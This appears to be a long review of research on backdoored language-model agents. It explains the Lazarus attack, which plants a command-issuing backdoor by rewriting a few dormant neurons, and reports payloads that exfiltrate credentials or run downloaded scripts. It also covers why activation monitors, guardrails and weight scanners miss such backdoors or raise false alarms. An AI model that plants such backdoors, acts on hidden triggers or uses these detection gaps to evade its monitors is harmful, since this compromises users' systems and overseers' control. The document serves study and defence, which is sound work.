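The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that nobody hears about the most successful operations, because victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to advertise. Backdoors are also unusually hard to notice. They stay inactive in almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, and the user may still get the right result when one fires. Someone who did notice a leak would probably blame the web page or an ordinary mistake. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) observes that attacks on agents are often planted in one component and take effect later in another, which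 makes the cause harder to trace.

The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that no backdoored agent models are in use, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten such models were in use, and each had a 5% chance that someone would find its backdoor and report it publicly. The chance of no public case would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that there were ten such models or none would, after seeing no public case, lower the probability of ten only from 50% to about 37%.

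A better reason to think such attacks are still rare is that attackers have easier options. A tampered package needs no training run or trigger, and it can steal credentials no matter which model the victim uses.

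## Experiments that edit a model's weights directly

An attacker who can write to a model's weight file can plant a backdoor without a poisoned dataset or a long training run. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than ten neurons to make an agent issue one fixed command when a trigger appears. Lazarus worked almost every time on one small model and less reliably on two larger ones.

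Editing weights to plant a backdoor predates Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues cite work on image classifiers from 2020 and 2022, and BadEdit, a 2024 method that adapted techniques for changing the facts stored in a language model. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open model to output one false claim and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests. Its payload was the false claim, whereas Lazarus produces a command that a harness will run.

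### What a dormant neuron is

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and after the last layer the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds more or less strongly to the current list, and then adds its own fixed set of numbers in proportion to that response:

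$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $h$ is the current list, $a_n(h)$ is the strength of neuron $n$'s response, and $w_n$ is what the neuron adds. In the last layer, these additions affect the choice of the next token almost directly, so one neuron with a strong response can determine that token.

Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The models have many dormant neurons. Switching off 128 neurons in the last layer of two of the models changed the probability of any given next token by at most about 2 percentage points on average. An attacker can overwrite such neurons with little effect on the model's normal performance.

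Lazarus assigns each chosen neuron one token of the command. In TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that "one reprogrammed neuron can inject one token." The first neuron responds when the trigger is in the context and makes the first token by far the most likely. The second responds when the trigger is present and the first token has just appeared, and so on to the end of the command. A command of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

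The unaltered layers register the trigger, which is the harder part of the task. By the last layer, the activations differ enough that simple classifiers could tell contexts with the trigger from those without it with over 96% accuracy in all three models. Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough for the backdoor, with little change to ordinary predictions. But the second part of the proof requires triggered and clean contexts to be completely separable, which the classifiers' accuracy makes plausible but does not establish.

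### How much training the method needs

Lazarus has two versions. The first calculates new weights for a few neurons directly, and the second adjusts the same neurons over several hundred training steps. Zeng and colleagues say Lazarus works "without model training", which is true only of the first version, but their main results come from the second. When the trigger was an observation, the first version disturbed ordinary predictions over a thousand times as much as the second on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model for command-line work.

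Even when the researchers skipped the calculation and trained the chosen neurons from their original values, the backdoor worked in 78 to 98% of cases on new tasks in the two models they tried. Lazarus, as tested, is therefore close to a very narrow kind of fine-tuning. It shows that a backdoor can fit into seven neurons, but the backdoors in the fine-tuning studies may involve many more.

### Results by model and amount of data

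The table gives the results for observation triggers, with the tuned version.

| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used for the edit | Attack success | Payload without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

Only 7 of the 23 examples contained the trigger. More data mainly reduced the disturbance to Nemotron's ordinary predictions, by a factor of about eight. For Qwen, that disturbance was already small, and more data instead raised the success rate. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), success on Qwen and the third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up.

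Nemotron had an easier test, so these figures do not show that it is easier to attack. Zeng and colleagues tested Nemotron with a single harness, but Qwen and Gemma with several, including one absent from the data used for the edit. The attack's success rate against Qwen was 98% on validation examples, which came from the same harnesses as that data, and 84% on the final test.

More than half of the triggered test cases were fresh runs of tasks that had also supplied examples for the edit. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the success rate on new tasks alone was 100% for Nemotron and 85% for Qwen.

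In these tests, a success means that the model predicted every token of the command in a recorded session, given the correct earlier tokens each time. This is less than a completed attack, and the command only printed a harmless marker. The researchers let only Nemotron write freely, in a separate test with at most two replies per session. It produced the command in 98.7% of sessions with an observation trigger and 98.9% of those with a trigger in the request, so the easier measure was not misleading for this model.

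The free-writing test did produce false triggers. With the observation trigger, the command appeared in 0.14% of clean sessions, or about three in 2,169. At that rate, a thousand independent clean sessions would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one false trigger. The rate for working agents may be higher, because roughly half of the clean cases were ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics or science, with no tools involved.

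The Hacker News describes one live demonstration, in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. After the server returned a connection error, the model issued a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full control of the test machine. This shows that the whole attack can work, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

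### Scores on ordinary tests

Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". They compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, one for each type of trigger.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger in an observation | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

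AIME is a mathematics competition. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, the score fell from 41 of 88 tasks to 37, with one attempt at each task. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss of several points. Someone who saw only the edited model's score would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Triggers in observations and in requests

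Unlike the early shopping experiments, Lazarus shows no sign that observation triggers are harder to plant than triggers in the request. On new tasks, both kinds worked every time in Nemotron, and in Qwen the observation trigger succeeded in 85% of cases and the request trigger in 82%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Zeng and colleagues count a trigger as an observation trigger if it appears in a tool's output or in the agent's own text, and they do not report the two separately. Second, they chose common words that appeared in about half of the agent's recorded tasks. The word for Qwen was "django", a popular toolkit for building websites. A session containing that word is probably about repairing Django, so the model's internal state may distinguish the session from others before the word appears. Zeng and colleagues tested this with classifiers that saw only the context before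 the trigger, and the classifiers still did better than chance. Some of the backdoor's success may therefore come from recognising the kind of task.

A real attacker is unlikely to want a trigger that fires in half of all tasks. The phrase inserted into requests is a better model of a rare trigger and worked about as well, but the agent saw it in the request rather than coming across it while working.

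Most of the recorded sessions covered only two calls to the model. In longer sessions of up to eight calls, success on Nemotron stayed at 98.6% or higher. Zeng and colleagues say that improving the observation trigger's results in Qwen and Gemma at this length may take more data or tuning. Even the longest sessions were short compared with those of agents that may make hundreds of calls.

The coding backdoors of Syros and colleagues almost never worked on unfamiliar projects unless the training examples included reasoning about the trigger. The Lazarus examples go straight from the trigger to the command without such reasoning. A model can therefore act on a trigger without first writing about it, at least when the attacker edits the layer that chooses the next token.

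### Carry-over to another harness

A chain of neurons that writes one exact sequence of tokens will fail in a harness that expects a different format. Zeng and colleagues made a separate edit to Qwen to test whether one backdoor could work in several harnesses. This edit changed 60 neurons instead of six, and its payload deleted a decoy folder. The examples covered 15 formats, 13 of which the researchers produced by rewriting existing sessions.

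| Harness | Format in the examples | Exact command predicted |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
| Terminus-2 | Yes | 26.2% |
| swe-agent | No | 40.0% |

The 40% is 22 of 55 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to over 50%. It is higher than the rate for Terminus-2, which the model had seen. In 88 of the 96 failures with Terminus-2, the model got every token of the command right but made a mistake in the surrounding format. Overall, it got the command right in 122 of 130 Terminus-2 cases, or 94%. In *Kerkoporta*, by contrast, when models were moved to a new harness, most failures happened because the model did not act on the trigger at all.

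Exact format is therefore an obstacle for this method, and the edit that partly overcame it was ten times the size of the one used for the headline result. The carry-over result also comes from recorded sessions, so no agent deleted anything.

### Why a short command can be enough

The size of the edit limits the command to six or seven tokens, but Zeng and colleagues argue that this doesn't limit what the attacker can do. A short command can fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. The model has to write this command only once, and everything after that happens outside the model.

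The program runs with the agent's permissions, so it can read any source code, passwords and access keys that the agent can, and send them away. Zeng and colleagues compare the result to a remote login in the user's name. They say OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, another widely used agent program, grant the necessary access by default. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of payload in their pretraining experiments.

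The argument holds for an agent that can run commands and reach the attacker's server. Without the network connection, the attacker is limited to commands that fit in a few tokens, such as one that deletes a folder.

It also assumes that a command with a real web address works as reliably as the test marker. Such a command may need more tokens, all of which must be correct. The demonstration with ten neurons shows that this is possible, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeds. They also did not measure whether the agent then finishes the user's task, which affects how soon anyone would notice. The trigger stays in the agent's context, so the model might issue the command again.

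### Who could make the edit

The attacker in this experiment can change the model's weights before deployment but cannot control the harness or the user's requests. The attacker could be a stranger who republishes an open model. People often download versions that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, so an altered file does not look unusual.

The other is an insider at a company that develops its own models. An outsider could get the same access with a stolen account or, as Pogorelec reports, by compromising the system where the company builds or stores its models. A company that avoids third-party checkpoints is still exposed to these attacks. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights, so they depend on the developer to do it.

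Someone with write access could also replace the model with one that was given a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning. Lazarus takes less work because it needs few examples and little computing power. The attacker can also make the edit after the developer's last round of training and testing, so the backdoor does not have to survive either. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning or compression by a user.

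Zeng and colleagues recommend digital signatures that record where a model came from and reveal any change made after signing. An insider who makes the edit before signing would still get a valid signature, since it certifies only who signed the file and that it has not changed since. Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that searches the weights for marks left by such edits.

### An idea from a coding agent

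The central idea is that dormant neurons can each supply one token of a command. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered this in February 2026 and wrote an early version of the method. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous, although TechRadar reports that Papailiopoulos had asked Claude to investigate whether someone could put a backdoor into a model without retraining it. The researchers shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent the following months working out the theory, testing it on more models and developing defences.

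Zeng and colleagues conclude that coding assistants can lower the practical barriers to attacks on model weights. Their single case is limited evidence of how much an assistant would help a novice, because the researchers were experts who knew what to ask and could judge the answer. But Opus 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and attackers can now use the published method without having to rediscover it.

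## Tests of detection and containment

Researchers have tested methods that look for backdoors in a model's internal activity, behaviour, training data or weights. Several methods caught most of the backdoors in their own tests, but many also flagged a lot of clean models or tasks, and some tests used only triggers in the request or the system prompt. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes defences made specifically for agents as scarce. Restricting an agent's actions works even if nobody finds the backdoor, but it can't stop a payload that looks like an ordinary choice.

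### Internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers, called activations, as the model reads and writes. A detector can learn what these look like on clean tasks and flag unusual ones. Yang and colleagues tried this on their shopping agents in 2024, using a method developed for text classifiers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean cases, the detector missed every case with the trigger in the search results and 83 to 96% of cases with the trigger in the request.

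The activations contained some information about the observation trigger. A triggered case had a more unusual score than a clean one in 62 to 69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The detector did best when it was given the step at which the trigger appeared, which a real defender would not know, but even then it missed every triggered case at the chosen threshold.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detection to the length and variety of an agent's output. A text classifier gives one short label, while an agent writes a new thought at every step, and the sign of the backdoor may be one brand name in a long thought. More steps also create more chances for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of clean ten-step tasks and over 99% of clean hundred-step tasks. To flag only 5% of clean hundred-step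 tasks, it could flag only about one clean step in 2,000, and with such a strict threshold it would miss more attacks.

Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a preliminary test that compared the probabilities of an agent's output tokens with those of a reference model. The signs of an attack could be faint, delayed, or mixed with ordinary reasoning and tool results.

Detectors have done much better on chatbots. Matsuoka cites simple classifiers that separated triggered from clean activations almost perfectly, even when researchers built them from general examples that did not contain the trigger. But the backdoors in those models caused an obvious change in a single reply, so the classifiers may not work as well when a backdoor causes one odd action in a long task.

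Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights on their data-leaking agents. It identifies the main changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights, then flags tasks in which the model's activations align unusually closely with those changes. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of clean customer service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks, so it could not distinguish triggered web tasks from clean ones.

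They attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal behavior used to train the detector. In the customer service test, these were mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked unusual by comparison. This explanation fits the web test less well, because its training examples came from the same copied websites as the test tasks.

### Thoughts and actions

Li and colleagues built ReAgent, a defence that looks for two kinds of inconsistency. After each step, it checks whether the agent's action fits its thought. At the end of the task, it reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares the result with the real request. If a user asked for a list of errors in a log file and the thoughts mention deleting files, the reconstruction won't match the request. The agent's own model does the checking, so the user doesn't need a second model, but the model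 doing the checking also contains the backdoor.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates across three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Where the payload shows | Attacks missed | Clean behaviour flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System commands | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| System commands | Actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
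| Database | Actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

Three general-purpose defences did much worse than ReAgent, missing 46 to 99% of attacks. On system tasks with the more capable GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of clean behaviour. In one test, asking the model to explain each verdict cut false alarms from 38% to 6%.

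All the triggers in these tests, such as the word "sneaker", were in the user's request. ReAgent doesn't search for the trigger, so it might work equally well when the trigger is in an observation, but Li and colleagues did not test this. A bigger drawback is that ReAgent makes the comparison with the request only after the task has ended, so it can explain why files were lost but can't stop an agent from deleting them.

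Li and colleagues describe a preference for one brand as especially hard to catch, because buying Adidas sneakers does fulfil a request for sneakers. ReAgent still caught 52 to 90% of these purchases, probably because the agent's thoughts mentioned Adidas and the request did not. False alarms were most common in this task, and one reason may be that every shopping agent has to choose a brand.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls instead of its thoughts. They trained Qwen3 agents to upload the user's credentials once the date in the system message reached 2026, so the trigger was not an observation. The agents uploaded the credentials alongside the tool call the user had asked for, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned the upload.

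The monitor has two stages. A small classifier grades every call, and those it marks as critical go to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. On about 10,000 calls, the classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The second stage cut the false alarms to 1.73% without missing an upload, adding an average of half a second per call.

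Every malicious call in the test was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the classifier would detect other payloads. Still, it is encouraging that the classifier's training data did not include that upload. The false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks because it applies to each call. If errors are independent, a clean task with 100 calls has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. A stronger judge lowered the rate to 0.67% per call, which gives a 49% chance for the same task, but it took almost four times as long.

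A detector trained on trajectories from one model may fail on those from another. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested this with 1,198 trajectories from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detectors used 51 features, such as how long each step took, the order of the tool calls and the amount of data passing through them. They classified 92.7% of trajectories correctly when the training and test data came from the same model, but only 49.2%, no better than guessing, when the data came from different models.

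Sanna mainly blames the timing features, which vary a lot between models and may partly reflect the speed of each company's servers. A detector trained on all six models was 90.6% accurate with the model's identity as an input and 89.8% accurate without it, so nearly all the improvement came from the broader training data.

None of the six models had a backdoor in its weights. Sanna simulated the attacks by putting harmful examples in the prompt or tampering with the tools. The study is therefore evidence about how badly behaviour monitors transfer between models, but only indirect evidence about how well they would detect a backdoor in the weights.

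### Training data and guardrail models

A developer can screen training traces before using them. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, and the second is the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Poisoned traces, web | Poisoned traces, customer service | Misled teacher, web | Misled teacher, customer service |
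|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these results are close to useless. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer service data because those conversations naturally contain addresses and card numbers. Boisvert and colleagues say the guardrails fail because they check inputs and outputs in isolation, while an action's harm depends on its context. For example, sending a customer's details to a logging tool can be either routine or a leak.

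The exception is AprielGuard, which caught 69.3% of the web examples in which planted instructions had misled the teacher. These examples contain the attacker's instructions in plain words, which gave the guardrail more to recognise. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the remaining examples, about 380, would still be enough to compromise the student. This is uncertain, because 380 is between the number of examples that had almost no effect in their other web attack and the number that worked almost every time.

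They also treat the guardrail only as a filter. A developer who saw about 860 alarms from a tool that had raised none on clean data would have good reason to discard the whole batch and find out where it came from.

Adding clean data is a poor substitute for screening out poisoned examples. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

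Guardrails were little more effective when applied to the finished agent. In customer service tasks, the agent trained by a misled teacher model leaked data every time, with or without a guardrail. In web tasks, LlamaFirewall reduced the leak rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian made no difference.

### Model weights

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for Lazarus edits. It measures five features, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large for its layer, and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint. It doesn't need a clean copy for comparison.

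The detector caught 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The test also favored the detector, which had been trained on other Lazarus edits of the same three models.

Two of the features came from studying how AI auditors found the edits, and the other three from knowing how Lazarus constructs them. With only the first two, the detector caught as many edits but flagged 32% of clean checkpoints. The lower false alarm rate therefore depends on knowing how the attack works, and the detector would probably catch few backdoors created by ordinary fine-tuning.

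Zeng and colleagues also gave two AI models up to two hours to audit each checkpoint directly, with no hints about the attack. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1 of 103 clean ones, but it reached no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints but also 41% of the edited ones.

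For ordinary fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues compared how far a suspect model had moved from its original with how far a clean model moved under the same training recipe. By their measure, the backdoored model moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one in the smaller size and 1.5 times as far in the larger. The tester must know the suspect model's recipe and train a clean model with it, which a large hosting site could do but most users could not.

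*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) scans 18 checkpoints by comparing weights, searching for triggers, and inspecting activations and outputs. It concludes that such scans can help decide which models to examine more closely, but can't certify a model as clean.

### Screening 10,000 checkpoints

The Lazarus figures show why a certificate is out of reach. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 checkpoints and 10 of them have a Lazarus backdoor. Nobody knows the real number, but backdoored models are presumably rare. The detector would produce

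$$10 \times 0.914 \approx 9 \text{ correct alarms}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.097 \approx 969 \text{ false alarms}$$

The chance that a flagged checkpoint really has a backdoor is then

$$\frac{9}{9 + 969} \approx 0.9\%$$

Although the detector catches nine backdoors in ten, more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false because clean checkpoints far outnumber backdoored ones. For most alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09%. To show that a detector met this threshold, researchers would have to run it on more than 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm.

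Screening would still be worth doing. Only about one of the roughly 9,000 checkpoints without an alarm would have a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 at the start. The 978 flagged checkpoints could then go through a slower test. If GPT-6 Astra audited them all, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would confirm about 7 of the 9 real cases and raise about 9 false alarms. Nearly half of the final alarms would then be correct, and the auditing would take at most 2,000 hours. This estimate is fragile because it relies on a false alarm rate of 1 in 103. If the true rate were 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms.

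The same problem affects monitors that watch agents as they run. Sanna gives the example of a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are compromised. The best detector would catch 93 of them and wrongly flag about 703 clean sessions, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

### Searching for the trigger or the payload

A defender who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor by trying it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers developed to find triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings, and the model often writes out pieces of its training data.

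The scanner then collects the strings that keep recurring and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger changes what the model writes and makes its output more predictable. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload beforehand, and often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

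According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Matsuoka reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. The payloads in these tests were text, so it is unclear how well the scanner would work on an agent whose payload is a tool call.

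The scanner is meant for triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a message expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it did not evaluate the full scanner.

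*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that finds triggers from a model's weights, without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The result is promising, but both models in this test had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the method is not yet a tool for current agents.

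Pallakonda and colleagues looked for the payload instead. They gave their backdoored models ordinary requests without the trigger and turned up the randomness of the output. At the highest setting, the models made the malicious upload in 2 to 4% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% at the lowest. A clean model never did so in 12,000 trials.

The researchers could count the uploads because they knew what to look for. A defender would need something like their two-stage monitor to recognise a suspicious call. That monitor has a false alarm rate of 1.73%, which is nearly as large as the signal. The researchers also tried four standard tests of safety and truthfulness, which did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

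### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Clean fine-tuning usually leaves a backdoor in place, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Some researchers instead plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives a reason this might work. Within one type of task, different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing one backdoor may damage mechanisms the other relies on.

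*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes 115 experiments with this approach on a tool-using agent with 8 billion parameters. The backdoors' actions included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. In the other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

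Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The more reliable version taught the agent to continue the user's task when it saw the known trigger. It brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases and lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. Planting alone was less effective in models with two to four unknown backdoors, erasing only about 36% of them, but the full procedure removed 19 of 21.

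These are the best removal results for agents so far, but they come from one model and one set of tasks, and the triggers were in the system prompt or in the language and style of the request. The researchers also built both backdoors the same way, training the agent to announce each trigger it recognised, so the two may have shared more of the model's internal mechanisms than an attacker's backdoor and a defender's would. The researchers still found traces of trigger recognition inside a cleaned model, although it behaved normally.

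The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes three other methods. The first removes suspicious directions of change from the small set of weights added by fine-tuning. It cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second steers the backdoor during training into a separate block that the developer can later switch off. In most tests, this cut attack success from 100% to between 0 and 10%, but it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model. The third plants several known backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find the components they share, then suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model. As Antipov describes them, the tests covered answers, refusals and written code rather than actions by an agent.

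Cleaning every model as a precaution can damage models that have no backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies a method like Antipov's first one. Cleaning a backdoored model left its general reasoning intact, with 38.3% of test questions correct compared with 38.7% for the original model. But cleaning a clean model damaged its fine-tuned skill, because the method doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. On a site where 999 of 1,000 models are clean, nearly all the damage would be to models that never had a backdoor. The paper therefore recommends testing a model's behaviour first and cleaning only the suspicious ones.

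### Limits on what the agent can do

An owner can also assume that a backdoor may be present and restrict the agent with limits like those Microsoft recommends. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works on copies of files. The studies did not measure how well such limits perform, so the table is based on what each payload needs to work.

| Payload | What would stop it or limit the damage |
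|---|---|
| Deleting a project folder | A sandbox with a copy of the project, or confirmation before deletion |
| Sending private data to the attacker's server | Blocking unapproved network addresses |
| Downloading and running a program | Blocking unapproved addresses, with a sandbox to limit the damage |
| Transferring money or emailing an outsider | Confirmation that shows the amount and recipient |
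| Sending every translation through one service | A list of approved services, if that service is not on it |
| Writing code with predictable random numbers | Expert review of the code |
| Buying a preferred brand | No limit on permissions, short of a ban on purchases |

Such limits work best against payloads that the user's task doesn't require. An agent that summarises a project doesn't need to delete it or contact an unknown server, so the owner can forbid both without losing anything. The download command in the Lazarus and pretraining experiments is a payload of this kind, as are most of the payloads in *Kerkoporta*.

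Network limits alone are not enough, because some payloads need only a connection the owner has already approved. For example, an agent that handles email must be able to send it, so the owner has to rely on confirmation before sending or on rules about who may receive what.

Confirmation works only if the person pays attention. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps getting things right. In their experiment, 95 to 97% of the malicious uploads came alongside the call the user had requested, where they are easy to overlook. Users are more likely to check carefully if the harness requires confirmation only for a few serious actions, such as payments and deletions. Zeng and colleagues also advise owners to log commands, file changes and network calls, which helps investigators even when nobody stopped the action.

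A backdoor that makes an agent prefer one brand escapes these defenses because the harmful action is the one the user asked for. A confirmation message would show a pair of Adidas sneakers at a reasonable price, and most people would approve it. A single purchase gives almost no evidence of a backdoor, but a series of purchases can reveal one. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, clean models chose Adidas in at most 9% of cases and the backdoored one in 78%. If those rates held for ten independent purchases, a clean agent would have less than a 1% chance of choosing Adidas four or more times, while the backdoored agent would almost certainly do so. Few individual shoppers buy enough sneakers to make this comparison, but a company that runs a shopping agent for thousands of customers could make it easily if it tracked which brands the agent chose.

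## Whether these implants pursue an aim or repeat a fixed act

Most of the backdoors in these experiments make an agent perform one action the attacker chose in advance. A more worrying implant would give the agent an aim, such as leaking a company's data by whatever means it can find. The difference is clearest when the harness blocks an action, because a fixed act then fails, whereas an agent with an aim would try another way to get the same result. None of the agent experiments shows such an aim, although researchers have trained something closer to one into chatbots.

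### From one command to a standing aim

The table orders the agent experiments by how much of the behaviour the attacker decides in advance. It leaves out attacks that do not alter the model.

| What the model learns | Agent experiments |
|---|---|
| A fixed action after a trigger | BadAgent, Jiao, Ye, Luo, Cheng, Boisvert, Pallakonda and Zeng, each with colleagues; Syros and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
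| A fixed preference, applied to whatever options turn up | Yang and colleagues |
| An ordered sequence, in which each action waits for its cue | Qiu and colleagues; Dai and colleagues |
| A plan adapted to what the agent finds | None |
| A standing aim that needs no trigger | None |

The experiments on written reasoning fit the first two rows. Foerster and colleagues diverted a model from one mathematics problem to another, fixed one, and Chaudhari and colleagues trained a model to prefer one VPN. Models that write their own triggers are harder to classify, because the trigger removes a restraint and the harm depends on what the user then asks for.

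Yang and colleagues' backdoored agent prefers Adidas, but it shops normally when a page of results has no Adidas sneakers. An agent that aimed to sell Adidas would search again. The preference can look like an aim because the agent buys Adidas from many different pages of results.

The attack by Dai and colleagues seems to follow a set of separate rules, although it also looks purposeful because it stays inactive across sessions until the right tools are available. When the training examples for one step were missing, the model did not work out a replacement from the rest of the attack. But models of this size might have failed to do this even if they had an aim.

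*AI Integrity* (2026) sorts hidden changes to a model's behaviour into three broader categories: ideological bias, basic backdoors and "sophisticated secret loyalties". A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group. In its full form, it would belong in the last row of the table.

### What transfers to new situations

The main evidence that models learn more than a fixed act is that the backdoors transfer to situations absent from training. The pretraining backdoor worked equally well on file paths absent from the poisoned text, and rules stated in prose worked far better than demonstrations. The coding backdoor also worked, though less reliably, in harnesses the model had not seen in training.

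These results show that a model can learn to recognise a trigger in new surroundings. They are much weaker evidence that it can respond in new ways, because the payload was the same command each time. The best evidence of a flexible response comes from Codex, where the model had to put the command into a form missing from its training examples and did so in 37% to 63% of runs. This shows some flexibility in how the model issues a command, but the command's purpose stayed the same.

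Other results suggest that even recognition of the trigger is often shallow. The coding backdoor never worked on unfamiliar projects at poison rates of 10% or below. Even at 50%, it almost never worked on them without written reasoning about the trigger. When Syros and colleagues made the backdoor depend on a particular tool, they shuffled the order of the tools in the training examples to keep the model from learning the tool's position in the list instead.

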